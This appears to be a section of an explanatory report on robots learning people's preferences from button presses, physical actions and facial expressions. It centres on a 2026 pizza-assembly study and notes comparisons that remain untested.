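The 2026 pizza study by Candon and colleagues estimates the same people's preferences from explicit feedback, from implicit feedback and from both. Its implicit feedback came from what people did with the ingredients rather than from their faces, and research on faces still lacks this kind of comparison.

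The robot passed ingredients to a person, who assembled the pizza. Before starting, each person chose a preference, such as adding the cheese before the sauce or keeping only one ingredient on the table at a time. Eight numbers, w, represented these preferences. The method assumes that the person is more likely to take an action a in situation s if it has a higher reward R, which depends on w:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R(s, a))

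A high β means the person almost always chooses the best action, and β = 0 means they choose at random. The researchers adjusted β for each person using a practice pizza.

Suppose both the cheese and the sauce are within reach, and the one the person wants first has a reward 1 higher. With β = 1, someone who wants cheese first picks the cheese with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%, while someone who wants sauce first picks the cheese 27% of the time. Seeing someone pick the cheese favors "cheese first" by 2.7 to 1. If the robot later offers cheese before sauce and the person presses the approval button, the same formula gives another factor of 2.7. Together, the two observations favor "cheese first" by about 7.4 to 1.

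Candon and colleagues searched for the values of w that made all of a person's actions and button presses most probable. Twenty-one people each made three pizzas. The robot did not adapt while they worked, and the researchers estimated the preferences afterwards.

| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 1.005 | 47% |
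| Person's own actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The error is the distance between the estimated and true values of w. The combination had the lowest error, but the three types of feedback did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.07). On the more practical measure, the share of actions that would go against the person's preferences, the combination did slightly worse than the person's actions alone. The researchers advise caution in interpreting these results.

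In simulation, the combination was clearly better, with an error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated people responded to every robot action and always gave correct feedback. Real people press buttons less often and less consistently, so buttons may add less in practice than they did in simulation.

The same calculation could use facial expressions if someone could estimate how likely each expression is after a good or bad action. A reaction mapping like EMPATHIC's could provide these estimates, but a person who smiles regardless of what the robot does could still mislead it.

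In the 2025 interview, Candon said she planned to add facial reactions and gestures that summer. Her Yale dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (2026), still treats facial expressions separately. One chapter uses them to predict preferences, and another combines button presses with people's physical actions.

### What recent studies leave untested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent from people's faces and compared it with one trained on the same people's button presses or ratings. Lee and colleagues came close in an earlier chatbot experiment, tuning models on faces, on ratings and on both. But they had much more facial data, with an expression for every remark and only one rating per conversation.

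Recent work on implicit feedback for robots also uses brain signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated arm that learned from these signals succeeded in 39% of tests late in training, compared with 54% for an arm trained with a detailed handmade reward. The study did not include an arm trained on explicit feedback.

Researchers could use the Nao recordings for an inexpensive first test of whether faces reduce the number of presses an agent needs. They could give a model information about the game and only the first five, ten or 20 key presses from each person, and have it predict the rest. They could then add the person's facial reactions and see whether the model reached the same accuracy with fewer presses. People pressed the keys so rarely that even 72 participants might not provide enough presses to detect a small improvement.
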